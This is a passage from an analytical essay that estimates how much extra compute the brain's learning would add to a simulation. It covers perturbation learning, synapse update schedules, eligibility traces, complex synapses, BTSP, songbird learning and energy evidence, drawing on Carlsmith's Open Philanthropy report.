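For very large models, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proposed a kind of noise that takes less compute in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). In its simplest form, the noise for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs comes from multiplying every number in one list of 1,000 random numbers by every number in another, instead of drawing a million random numbers. Kang and colleagues point out that this saves compute but does not change how the error of the estimate grows with the number of weights.

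Developers also use perturbation to fine-tune large language models, which means adjusting a model that has already had most of its training. Hübotter and colleagues say an important attraction is that it saves memory, since the computer does not have to store activity for a backward pass. Although d/K would seem to rule out perturbation for models with billions of weights, it probably works here because backpropagation has already built most of the useful structure, so the model needs only a few kinds of adjustment. Its success in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it could have trained the model from the start.

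### Do people learn from too little data?

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Richards argues against perturbation. He says that humans can learn many tasks that did not exist while we were evolving, and that they need less data to do so than weight perturbation would.

The numbers support him if every neuron takes part in the search. Someone who learns to drive in 50 hours has 180,000 seconds of practice. With 1e11 perturbed neurons and one trial per second, the relative squared error would be more than 500,000. There are three good replies, but each changes the assumption that one reward has to train the entire brain.

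**Low-dimensional tasks.** Learning to drive may require changing only a small part of the brain, or changing it in only a few directions. If the search covered 10,000 dimensions, 180,000 trials would reduce the relative squared error to 0.06. Perturbation works well on some small motor tasks. Dalm and colleagues trained a network with 71 neurons to control a robot arm, and their best version of node perturbation had a final error of 9.79, compared with 9.48 for ordinary backpropagation. Songbirds may also learn their songs by perturbation. But learning to read or do physics could involve far more of the brain than learning a single movement.

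If each small group of neurons had its own reward signal, that signal would not include the noise from every other group. With a million groups of 100,000 neurons, d would be 100,000 for each group. Ren and colleagues tried something similar, using about a quarter of a million separate error scores in one of their larger networks. On small colour photographs, their method got 30.7% of the test pictures wrong, slightly fewer than backpropagation's 33.6%. On ImageNet, it cut the error rate of node perturbation from 98.8% to 58.4%.

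Most of the remaining gap on ImageNet came from the local scores. When Ren and colleagues trained the same network with exact gradients of those scores, the error rate was still 54.4%, because each part of the network learned to improve its own score instead of helping the later parts. Each local score was also calculated using the correct label for the picture. A brain would need some way to produce useful local rewards, which could require much of the machinery that perturbation was supposed to avoid.

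**Innate structure.** Evolution may have supplied circuits that need only small adjustments to handle new tasks. A child learning to read already has a visual system that can recognise shapes, much as a language model already has most of its abilities before fine-tuning. Richards told Open Philanthropy that researchers don't have a good understanding of how much human learning is truly general-purpose. If much of it is specialised, his argument is weaker. However, learning by perturbation would then explain less of human ability, because evolution would have supplied more of it.

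So Richards's argument is convincing against the idea that the brain learns by perturbing everything and waiting for a single reward. It is much less convincing if the brain uses perturbation only in particular circuits, or combines it with other learning rules.

### Low cost per second, high total cost

Longer training can make up for much of the noise in weight perturbation. In the comparison by Züge and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits with 92.3% accuracy after 50,000 updates using weight perturbation, against 97.7% with gradient descent. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, continued for about 450,000 updates with larger batches and reached about 97%.

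With batches of 4,000, the network reached 96.8% after training on 1.8 billion images, counting repeats. A person viewing one image per second would take 57 years to see that many. Inoue's backpropagation network reached 97.4% after 600,000 images.

Weight perturbation took less compute per image than backpropagation. It needed two forward passes, one clean and one noisy, while backpropagation needed the equivalent of about two to three. With batches this large, the noise and weight changes added almost no compute per image. But over the whole of training, weight perturbation used at least 2,000 times as much compute (the equivalent of 3.6 billion forward passes, against at most 1.8 million) and reached slightly lower accuracy. Deeper networks did worse, and with five hidden layers and batches of 4,000, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed.

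Suppose the brain does learn by perturbation and has ways to keep its search small. A machine that copied the whole method would need perhaps 1.02 to 2 times the static budget and would learn as quickly as a person. If it copied only the random noise, it would need many more trials. Reducing the error of a single gradient estimate to the size of the gradient would take 1e11 one-second trials if it perturbed neurons, or 1e14 if it perturbed synapses. To finish those trials within 30 years, it would have to run 100 or 100,000 times as fast as the brain. With a static budget of 1e15 FLOP/s, that would take at least 1e17 or 1e20 FLOP/s, compared with 3e15 for backpropagation.

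## How often must each synapse be updated?

The overheads for backpropagation and its alternatives are based on the assumption that a network learns once per example. Spiking neurons have no such schedule, so a synapse could change whenever a spike arrives, every millisecond, or only occasionally. How often it changes can affect the compute needed far more than which learning rule it follows.

Take a brain with 1e14 synapses that each receive one spike per second, at one FLOP per spike. Held static, it needs 1e14 FLOP/s. Now add a learning rule that takes four FLOPs to update one synapse:

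| When each synapse updates | FLOP/s for learning | Total FLOP/s | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a minute | 7e12 | 1.07e14 | 1.07× |
| At each spike (once a second) | 4e14 | 5e14 | 5× |
| Every millisecond | 4e17 | 4e17 | about 4,000× |

Updating once a minute adds 7%, which is negligible when the static estimate already spans a factor of 10,000.

The overhead also depends on how much compute the static simulation uses. If spikes arrived only once every ten seconds, updating every millisecond would still take 4e17 FLOP/s, but the overhead would be 40,000×. At the original spike rate, if transmission took 100 FLOPs per spike instead of one, the overhead would be 41×. If the static simulation also updated every synapse each millisecond, at one FLOP per update, the overhead would be back to 5×. So it is safe to assume a small multiplier for learning only if learning updates run on the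 same schedule as the rest of the simulation.

### Rules for a single synapse

Neuroscientists usually describe learning with rules that use only the information available at one synapse. The classic ones are Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. Three-factor rules add an input from elsewhere, such as dopamine or an error signal.

Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo uses a rule of this kind in large brain simulations such as SPAUN, which has 6.5 million model neurons and can recognise patterns and control movements. The rule multiplies the activity of the two neurons and an error signal, then changes the weight. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, he says each update takes three to five operations per synapse and the total depends on how often the updates run. He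 typically simulates in steps of 1 millisecond. If every synapse in the example updated at every step, his rule would take 3e17 to 5e17 FLOP/s, compared with 3e14 to 5e14 FLOP/s if synapses updated only at spikes.

Many Hebbian rules also change a synapse when the receiving neuron fires. If that neuron also fires once a second, each synapse updates twice a second, and the overhead in the example rises from 5× to 9×.

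Sarpeshkar allows at least 10 FLOPs per spike for learning, a few more than Eliasmith's rule needs. In the passage that Open Philanthropy quotes from his 2010 book, Sarpeshkar assumes this figure rather than deriving it from a particular learning rule.

### Keeping a trace between spikes

Rewards often come after the activity that led to them, so a three-factor rule needs an eligibility trace, the same kind of fading record that e-prop uses. A spike raises the trace, which then decays. When dopamine arrives, the synapse changes in proportion to what is left of the trace.

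Suppose the trace decays with a time constant of one second. A simulation could multiply it by 0.999 every millisecond. After two seconds and 2,000 multiplications, a trace of 1 would have fallen to 0.135. Updating every synapse in the example this way would take 1e17 FLOP/s for the decay alone, which is 1,000 times the static budget.

This is unnecessary because the decay follows a known formula. The computer can store the trace and the time of the last spike, then wait until the next spike to calculate the decay factor, exp(−2) = 0.135. The update takes a subtraction, a division, an exponential, a multiplication to shrink the old trace and an addition for the new spike. Carlsmith quotes an allowance of ten operations for an exponential, which brings the total to about 14 FLOPs. With four more for the weight change, the overhead is 19×. A table of precalculated decay factors would replace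 the division and the exponential, reducing the overhead to about 8×.

Simulators already take a similar approach. Carlsmith mentions a 2009 cortical simulator that updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when something happened at them, and the event-driven version of e-prop does the same.

The shortcut can even handle dopamine that varies all the time. If the trace was *e* at time *t*₀, when the last spike arrived, the weight change by time *t* is

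Δw = e × ∫ M(s) exp(−(s − t₀)/τ) ds, taken from t₀ to t,

where M is the dopamine level and τ is the time constant. Only *e* and *t*₀ belong to the individual synapse. The computer can therefore keep one running total of M(s)exp(−s/τ) for all the synapses that receive the same signal. When a spike arrives, it takes the difference between the total now and the total at the last spike, then rescales it for that synapse. If each of 1e11 neurons had its own signal, updating the totals every millisecond at three FLOPs each would take 3e14 FLOP/s. That is three times the static budget in the example, but more than a thousand times less than updating every synapse.

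It stops working in several situations:

- **The synapse has its own continuous input.** If learning depends on the calcium level or voltage at each individual synapse, there is no shared total to keep.
- **The weight has a limit.** Suppose a weight is 9 and cannot go above 10. Dopamine pushes it up by 3 and then down by 3. Step by step, the weight goes to 10 and then to 7, but adding up the changes at the end leaves it at 9.
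- **The decay depends on something else.** If another changing chemical speeds up or slows down the decay, there may be no simple formula for the result.
- **There are no gaps.** Some neurons release their chemicals continuously instead of in response to spikes. Their synapses are always transmitting.

Even then, a simulation may not need 1-millisecond steps. A variable that changes over a second may need only ten or a hundred updates per second. In the example, a four-FLOP update 100 times a second still gives a large overhead, about 400×.

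### Synapses with several variables

The rules so far store each memory by changing a single weight, and later changes gradually overwrite the memory. Synapses that change easily learn quickly but also forget quickly, while synapses that resist change keep old memories but store new ones only weakly. Benna and Fusi (2015) call this the plasticity-rigidity dilemma in *Computational principles of biological memory*.

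Their solution gives each synapse a chain of variables that change at different speeds. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes, where each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is half as wide. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's weight, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The liquid slowly spreads into the other beakers. If new learning drains the first beaker, liquid flows back from the later ones and partly restores the old weight.

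The flow F from one beaker to the next is the width of the tube times the difference between the two levels. The level in beaker *k*, which has area A_k, then changes at the rate

(F_{k−1} − F_k) / A_k,

which is what flows in from the beaker before it, minus what flows out to the one after it, divided by its area.

With this design, a memory's strength falls in proportion to 1/√t. After 100 later memories it still has about a tenth of its strength, and after 10,000 about a hundredth. The number of memories a network can hold then grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses, rather than to the square root of that number. Benna and Fusi estimate that a brain with 1e14 synapses could hold almost 1e7 times as many memories. They assume random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who can read every synapse, so a real brain might gain much less.

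The chain can be short, because its longest timescale is about 2^(2m+1) memories for *m* variables. At one new memory per second, 15 variables would cover 68 years.

Carlsmith estimated that this model takes 2 to 30 times as many FLOPs as a model with one number per synapse, and marked the estimate as very uncertain. Both ends of that range seem to come from *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018). They gave each weight in a small network 30 variables, which suggests the factor of 30, but their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

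The difference comes mainly from how often they updated the chain. Their network learned from 64 past experiences after each game, changing its weights after every one. They then ran the chain once, with a time step 64 times as long, instead of running it after each change.

Updating one variable in the chain takes about five FLOPs, so 30 variables take 150. The network used the Adam optimiser, which brings ordinary learning to about 24 FLOPs per weight for each experience (2 for the forward pass, 4 for the backward calculations and 18 for Adam). For 64 experiences, this gives:

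| Chain updates | FLOPs per weight | Compared with ordinary learning | Compared with a static network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,536 | 1× | 12× |
| One per 64 experiences | 1,686 | 1.1× | 13× |
| One per experience | 11,136 | 7.3× | 87× |

The measured slowdown of 1.5 to 2× is larger than the 1.1× in the table, probably because the computer has to move 30 numbers per weight in and out of memory. This slowdown is relative to a network that was already learning, so it is not a learning overhead in the usual sense. Carlsmith groups it with the 2× for gradient descent, but the two factors would multiply in a network that used both.

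Kaplanis and colleagues also used more variables than they needed. With their settings, nine or ten of the 30 would have covered the whole of training. They opened the backward flow from the deeper variables gradually, and on their schedule at least the last dozen never influenced the weight.

In the worked example, updating all 30 variables at every spike would give an overhead of 151×. But the deeper variables barely change from one spike to the next. If each variable were updated half as often as the one before it, the chain would average fewer than 10 FLOPs per spike, for an overhead below 11×. Updating less often would be harder in Benna and Fusi's more realistic version, where each variable has a limited number of levels and moves randomly between them at every time step. But the slowest variable in one of their simulations had only two levels, so storing it doesn't require a floating-point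 number.

It is less clear that a brain-like machine needs such complex synapses. Kaplanis and colleagues trained their network alternately on two simple games, balancing a pole and catching falling fruit. After learning to catch fruit, ordinary networks had difficulty relearning the pole game and often failed, while the network with complex synapses relearned it quickly every time. But in early tests with larger networks on Atari games, complex synapses made it harder to reach the same level of performance. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) still calls such models promising. There are also other ways to store more memories. In the model in *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory*, synapses are simple and capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dendrites.

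### Do slow changes cost little?

Carlsmith argues that much of learning is too slow to need many FLOP/s. He cites a study of adult mice in which 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of the 1e14 synapses in the example changed in that time, about 4 million would change per second, compared with 1e14 spikes per second. Even at a million FLOPs per change, this would add only 4% to the static budget.

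This is convincing for the growth of new cells and connections, but existing synapses change strength faster. *Optimal Stimulation Protocol in a Bistable Synaptic Consolidation Model* gives timescales of hundreds of milliseconds for short-term changes, minutes to hours for the early phase of long-term change, and hours for later consolidation. Most of these changes are still slow compared with a 1-millisecond time step.

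However, a slow change can depend on fast calculations, as Carlsmith acknowledges. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone gives the example of the "flag" variables in three-factor rules, which mark a synapse as ready to change. Setting the flag might take a lot of fast computation, even if the flag has no effect until much later. Some synapses also respond to differences of a few milliseconds between the spikes of the two neurons they connect. A computer can account for these differences without updating the synapse every few milliseconds, by recording the precise time of each spike and comparing the times later.

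Simulating slow processes can also take a lot of compute if they interact with fast ones. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that researchers have often separated fast and slow processes because their experiments or computers required it, but that the two influence each other in the nervous system. In his report's endnotes, Carlsmith adds that a slow variable in a set of differential equations might take as many FLOP/s as a fast one. This is true if the program updates every variable at every step. That possibility is a good reason to be careful with the argument, but programs can often use longer steps for slow variables, as with the Benna–Fusi chain.

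A harder objection is that there may be very many slow processes. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla's estimate that each neuron performs 1e6 chemical "computations per second". For 1e11 neurons, that is 1e17 per second. If each computation takes one FLOP, this is 1,000 times the static budget in the example. Nobody knows how many of these computations matter for learning, and many may only keep the cell alive.

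### If ion channels learn too

Kording's suggestion that the brain tunes its ion channels is mainly a challenge to the baseline. To adjust a synapse usefully, a neuron must compute how that synapse affected its firing. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Kording argues that the same calculation applies to a channel, so a brain that can compute how to change its synapses could do the same for its channels with no additional computation. He says that neuroscientists rarely study channel tuning because current techniques are very bad at measuring it.

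A computer would still have to change each channel. Suppose there were 100 adjustable channels for every synapse, each with a four-FLOP update once a second. Learning would then take 4e16 FLOP/s, about 400 times the simple baseline. But if the channels matter enough to tune, a static model should probably include them too. They open and close within milliseconds, so at one FLOP per channel per millisecond, the static model would need 1e19 FLOP/s, and learning would add only 0.4% to that.

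There may be far fewer quantities to tune than channels, because a neuron could adjust how many channels of each type it has in a stretch of membrane. Kording would divide a neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces to model its firing. With 1,000 pieces and ten types of channel, each neuron would have 10,000 quantities to tune, or ten for every synapse in the example. Updating them once a second would take 4e15 FLOP/s.

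### How Carlsmith reached 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike

In the worked example, Carlsmith's budget for learning, which matches his budget for synaptic transmission, would give an overhead of between 2× and 101×.

Carlsmith's budget for learning has the same range as his budget for transmission and firing, about 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, because he did not analyse each part of the brain's work independently. He explains in his endnotes that he started from one FLOP per spike, then noted that 10 to 100 times as much would cover the main complications and most of the expert estimates he had collected.

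Here is what he thought different points in the learning range would cover:

- **Almost nothing.** Learning might be too slow to matter next to transmission.
- **1 to 10 FLOPs per spike.** This covers Hebbian rules, various estimates for short-term changes, and a factor of about two on a simple model of transmission.
- **100 FLOPs per spike.** This covers his high estimate for the Benna–Fusi model, with some room for other complications.

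Most of the experts' estimates fell within this range. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, expected a few FLOPs per spike to be enough for changes at synapses. Carlsmith also considered how much energy the brain spends on signalling.

His range depends on counting synapse updates by spikes. He points out that if each synapse needed X FLOPs every millisecond, learning would take X times 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. This is one of his reasons for giving a probability of about 20% that a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse would need between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s in total.

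For Hebbian rules and simple eligibility traces, it is reasonable to count updates by spikes, because a program can skip the time between them. The upper limit of 100 FLOPs per spike may be too low for complex synapses. A 15-variable Benna–Fusi chain takes about 75 FLOPs if every variable updates at every spike, but a 30-variable chain takes 150, so it stays within the limit only if the slower variables update less often.

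## What do experiments and energy use say about the brain's own rule?

The best recent evidence favours something like gradient learning in the cortex, because researchers have found error signals there that differ between neurons. Other circuits seem to work differently. Songbirds learn partly by trial and error, and some cells in the hippocampus learn from a single experience without a gradient. None of these findings implies a large compute overhead. Plasticity also seems to use little of the brain's energy, but energy use is a poor guide to FLOPs.

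### Error signals for individual neurons

Gradient methods mostly give each neuron its own error signal, which can push one neuron to fire more and its neighbour to fire less, while simple perturbation gives every neuron the same reward signal.

Researchers can't easily test which kind of signal an animal's neurons receive, because they don't usually know which way a particular neuron should change. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by assigning each neuron's role themselves. They let six mice rotate a striped pattern on a screen using only the activity of 8 or 10 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex. Half of these neurons, chosen at random, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and the other half turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got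 a drop of sugar water. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly because the neurons that turned the pattern away from the target became less active.

The researchers measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, at two points on each neuron's main dendrite. One was near the cell body and the other was further out, towards the branches where feedback probably arrives. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers used the inner signal to predict the outer one and studied the difference between the actual outer signal and the prediction. For example, if an inner signal of 10 usually goes with an outer signal of 5, but the outer signal is 6, the difference is +1.

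When the error was falling, the outer dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than predicted, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. When the error was rising, the pattern reversed. All six mice showed these differences, which remained when the researchers compared only neurons whose inner activity was the same in both conditions. A shared reward signal would have moved both groups in the same direction.

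In other mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that reduce activity in the outer dendrites. The error signals disappeared, and the mice learned poorly. The light also made the neurons less active overall. The researchers had recalibrated the task to allow for this, but the lower activity could still have impaired learning in some other way.

This is good evidence that the cortex has more to learn from than one shared reward. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation:

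- The signal depended on whether the error was rising or falling, while backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues think their results could also fit target propagation.
- Some neurons that had no control over the screen showed the same pattern, if their activity was correlated with that of the helpful or unhelpful group. The brain may therefore send errors to groups of similar neurons rather than to each one separately.
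- The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly. The experiment doesn't show whether errors can travel back through several layers.
- The signals may help with the task at that moment, instead of changing synapses.

The signals were also weak. Using only the dendrites' differences, a computer could classify trials as successful or unsuccessful with 57% accuracy before the outcome and 63% afterwards, compared with 50% by guessing.

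The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT. Mark Harnett, who led the team, calls it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. He says that learning from chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses share one signal. Simple perturbation needs so many trials for the same reason.

Perturbation could still help create these signals. In Kang and colleagues' image networks, feedback connections trained with noise carried the errors to individual neurons. Noise restricted to common patterns of activity also made the networks' representations more like those in the primate visual system than ordinary noise did. So we can't tell from a neuron-specific error in a dendrite how the brain learned to deliver it.

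If the cortex uses backpropagation or target propagation, the overhead is about 3× or 6× relative to a forward pass. The spike budget may already include much of that, but the comparison inside the dendrite would be extra. That comparison, predicting the outer signal from the inner one and subtracting, takes about three FLOPs per neuron. Doing this 1,000 times a second for 1e11 neurons would take 3e14 FLOP/s, less than a third of a static budget of 1e15.

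### Two rules in the same neuron

The algorithmic anchors apply one learning rule across a whole network, but a single neuron may use more than one. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses on pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned a movement. These neurons have apical dendrites that reach towards the brain's surface and basal dendrites that spread out around the cell body.

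Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as in a Hebbian rule. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses. When the researchers blocked the neuron's firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses were unaffected.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* quotes Komiyama as saying that the finding fundamentally changes our understanding of credit assignment. That seems too strong, because both rules use information available within the neuron, and neither result shows that the synapses received an error signal. The results fit models in which feedback reaches the apical dendrites and changes them separately, but they would also fit a brain that learned from local activity alone.

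Having two rules doesn't double the compute, because each synapse follows only one of them. The apical rule could take a lot of arithmetic if a computer compared every synapse with each of its neighbours. It takes less arithmetic to keep one fading record of recent activity for each short stretch of dendrite. At each spike, the computer updates the record and then uses it to change the synapse. Counted the same way as an eligibility trace, this takes about 18 FLOPs per spike. The overhead would be 19× on a baseline of one FLOP per spike and 1.18× on a baseline of 100.

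### Learning from a single experience

Gradient descent usually makes many small changes to connection strengths, but in the hippocampus, which forms memories of places and events, a neuron's synapses can change a lot after one experience. A plateau potential, which is a burst of electrical activity in the dendrites lasting tens to hundreds of milliseconds, triggers this change. It can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds before or after it. Neuroscientists call this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP.

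Researchers have mostly studied it in place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* describes neurons that abruptly began to fire at a new place during one lap of a track. This happened after about 23 laps on average, and the neurons had been active at that place in only about one of those laps.

In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) triggered plateaus by injecting current into place cells when mice running on a circular treadmill about 185 centimetres long reached chosen positions. They did this 26 times in 24 neurons that already had a preferred place. In most cases, the preferred place moved towards the chosen position, ending up about 20 centimetres from it on average.

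The plateaus strengthened weak synapses and weakened strong ones. For example, if the rule moved each affected synapse halfway towards a strength of 2, a synapse with a strength of 1 would rise to 1.5 and one with a strength of 4 would fall to 3. Milstein and colleagues also changed the neurons' voltage during the experiment and found that whether a synapse strengthened or weakened did not depend on how active the neuron was, which makes the rule unlike a Hebbian one.

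Learning from plateaus also differs from perturbation, because it doesn't depend on trying random changes and waiting for a reward. The plateau seems to signal the neuron to learn, and input from another region, the entorhinal cortex, helps trigger it. This is closer to giving the neuron a target than giving it a gradient.

The same process may work for smells. Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, recorded hippocampal neurons in 17 mice that had learned to report whether two smells matched. They looked for very large calcium events, which made up 0.76% of all events and probably reflect plateaus. When one occurred during a smell or up to half a second later, the neuron began responding to that smell about 8% of the time, compared with 0.28% after smaller events.

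They also used light to trigger large events in single neurons in three mice. Five of the 44 events that coincided with a smell produced a new response. None of the 33 events at other times did, nor did any of 34 attempts that produced only small events. This suggests the large events cause the learning, although five successes is a small number.

These events are rare, so updating synapses only when they occur would take little compute. By my count from Dorian and colleagues' totals, each active neuron had about three large events per session. A session contained 100 trials of at least 11 seconds each, so a neuron had at most one event every six minutes. Using four FLOPs to update a synapse at each event would take only 0.01 FLOP/s.

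Most of the work is in keeping track of which synapses were active. Take a synapse that receives one spike per second, at one FLOP per spike, and suppose a plateau affects synapses active up to eight seconds before or after it:

| What the computer does | FLOP/s for learning | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Updates a fading trace at every spike | 14 | 15× |
| Stores spike times, then calculates their effects only after a plateau | 0.6 | 1.6× |
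| Does the same with precalculated decay factors | 0.1 | 1.1× |

The methods that take less compute need more memory, because the computer has to store the times of recent spikes. They would take more compute early in training than later, because large events were more common on the first day of learning.

A rule that needs only one experience could save even more total compute if gradient descent would need many repetitions to learn the same thing.

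However, BTSP may account for only a small part of human learning. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) reports that the clearest evidence for it comes from the hippocampus as animals learn locations, with some evidence from the neocortex. Daniel Dombeck, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, has found it in some hippocampal cells but not others. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) lists BTSP's role outside the CA1 region of the hippocampus as an open question.

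Fast learning by itself doesn't show that a circuit uses BTSP, because other kinds of plasticity can also work over seconds or after one experience. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, report that irregular firing can extend the time window of an ordinary spike-timing rule to behavioural timescales. According to *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, one brief encounter with sticky tape changed the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions.

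### Songbirds and trial and error

Songbirds provide the best biological evidence for learning from random variation. A young zebra finch varies its song while it learns to copy an adult's. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues temporarily silenced a brain region called LMAN in young finches, and the birds' songs became much less variable. LMAN therefore seems to add variation that the bird can learn from.

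Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard showed in 2007 that adult Bengalese finches can learn from the small variations that remain in their songs. The researchers played a burst of noise to some birds whenever the pitch of a chosen syllable was too high, and to others whenever it was too low. The birds gradually changed the pitch to avoid the noise, which resembles learning by perturbation.

The reward signal fits too. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while playing sounds that made some syllables seem wrong. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an expected distortion did not happen.

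LMAN adds random noise to the song, but it also pushes the song in a useful direction. Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee found in 2009 that silencing LMAN removed some of a recently learned pitch change. In 2012, Jonathan Charlesworth and colleagues blocked LMAN's influence on the song during training. The pitch stayed the same during training but shifted in the right direction as soon as they removed the block, so the circuit had apparently learned from variations that LMAN didn't produce.

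Adjusting the pitch of one syllable is also a small search, which suits perturbation. In 2007, Ila Fiete and colleagues built a model of song learning based on perturbation, and changing the number of neurons had little effect on how long it took to learn. This supports the idea that perturbation can work even in a large network when the task is simple.

For this kind of circuit, a single noisy pass has an overhead of at most about 2×. The overhead could be lower on a spike budget, which already includes the spikes from LMAN. The evidence doesn't justify using the same method for the whole human brain, which has far more to learn.

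### Does learning use much energy?

Energy use provides a check that doesn't require knowing the brain's learning algorithm. Carlsmith cites Lennie's 2003 calculation that signalling uses more than half of the energy in the cortex. If energy were proportional to FLOPs, everything else, including plasticity, would use less compute than signalling, so the overhead would be below 2×.

Direct estimates suggest that plasticity uses far less energy than this limit allows. In *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (2019), Jan Karbowski used data on rat brains to estimate how much energy plasticity uses, focusing on the chemical reactions that change proteins at synapses. Plasticity typically used 4% to 11% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, the main way neurons activate one another. A naive conversion from energy to compute would put transmission and plasticity together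 at 1.04× to 1.11× the compute of transmission alone.

These figures are compatible with gradient learning, even with many settling steps, because the energy used to send errors as spikes counts as signalling, and only the final changes to the synapses count as plasticity.

Experiments on fruit flies suggest that forming lasting memories can take a lot of an animal's energy. In 2005, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found that flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner without food and water. In 2013, Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat found that starving flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory, and that forcing them to form it shortens their lives.

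Maxime Girard, Jiamu Jiang and Mark van Rossum used such experiments in 2023 to estimate that flies use about 10 millijoules for each bit they store. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so at 10 millijoules per bit it could store at most 2,000 bits per second, even if it did nothing else. Storing one bit per second would take only 0.05% of its power. Applying the fly estimate to humans is very rough, but the calculation shows how storing a memory can take a lot of energy without raising the brain's total energy use by much.

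Converting that energy into FLOPs would be a mistake. The V100, a computer chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s and draws roughly 300 watts, so it could perform about 3 billion FLOPs with 10 millijoules. Storing one bit takes far fewer FLOPs than that. Much of the fly's energy may go into building proteins, which a computer doesn't have to do.

A process that uses little energy in the brain can also take more arithmetic to simulate. An eligibility trace might fade because a molecule breaks down or drifts away, which takes the cell little or no extra energy, while a computer might need ten FLOPs to calculate the exponential decay. Energy can also vary when the arithmetic doesn't. A spike uses more energy when it travels farther, but can take the same number of FLOPs to simulate.

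Two learners that make the same changes can use different amounts of energy. In *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (2020), Ho Ling Li and Mark van Rossum modelled synapses that first store changes in a temporary form, which takes little energy, and later make some of them permanent, which takes more. Many of the temporary changes cancelled out before becoming permanent, which saved a lot of energy. This also worked with backpropagation, although the network still had to calculate all the changes.

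So the energy evidence is a reason to doubt that the brain constantly makes energy-intensive permanent changes, but it doesn't set a reliable upper limit on the compute needed to imitate the brain's learning.

### Could molecules be doing much more?

Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, doubts that anyone can set a limit on how much a neuron stores or computes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, he says that even with a billion transistors he would not know how to build a reasonable simulation of a neuron. Active dendrites might raise the compute by one to five orders of magnitude over a simple model. Some research explores whether neurons store information in DNA, and he says that molecular storage could change the estimates by several more orders of magnitude.

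The brain's energy use can't rule this out. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. If plasticity used one watt, it could in theory erase about 3e20 bits per second, or 3 million per second at each of 1e14 synapses. Real molecules are probably far less efficient, but that still leaves enough energy for a lot of hidden computation. Carlsmith uses the same principle to argue that matching the whole brain is unlikely to take more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

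Jonas's argument is stronger against claims to know what a neuron does than against claims that a given amount of compute would be enough, because a machine may not need to copy everything a neuron does. Jonas calls biology a mess that is probably far from maximally efficient, and allows that a piece of cortex might have several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than its task requires.

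Extra complexity might lower the relative overhead of learning. Jonas has heard arguments that dendrites mostly apply fixed, random transformations to their inputs and change little after the synapse. If simulating them raised the static budget from 1e15 to 1e18 FLOP/s while learning still took 2e15, the total would be much higher, but only 1.002× the static budget. If the dendrites or molecules also had to learn, learning would take more compute too.

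Richards is less sceptical than Jonas, but he is also unsure how much the molecular machinery at a synapse computes. His example in Open Philanthropy's notes is the post-synaptic density, a cluster of proteins on the receiving side, which researchers can't yet track precisely enough to find out. Disturbing these proteins changes how synapses learn, but Richards points out that this is little evidence that the proteins compute anything. Cutting the power to a computer's memory would also change what it stores, but that wouldn't show that the power supply does calculations.

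Richards suggested that the proteins might mainly maintain one synaptic weight. If so, the molecular complexity would add almost nothing to the compute for learning. Maintaining a weight is hard for a cell because its molecules keep breaking down and have to be replaced, but a computer can store a number without performing any FLOPs.

The experiments on BTSP give this simpler explanation some support. Milstein and colleagues could model the changes they saw using the timing of the plateau and the current strength of each synapse, without simulating its proteins. But they measured the cell's voltage, which combines the effects of many synapses. They could easily have missed a molecular state that differed from one synapse to the next, or affected only later learning.

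## How does the overhead enter forecasts of AI timelines?

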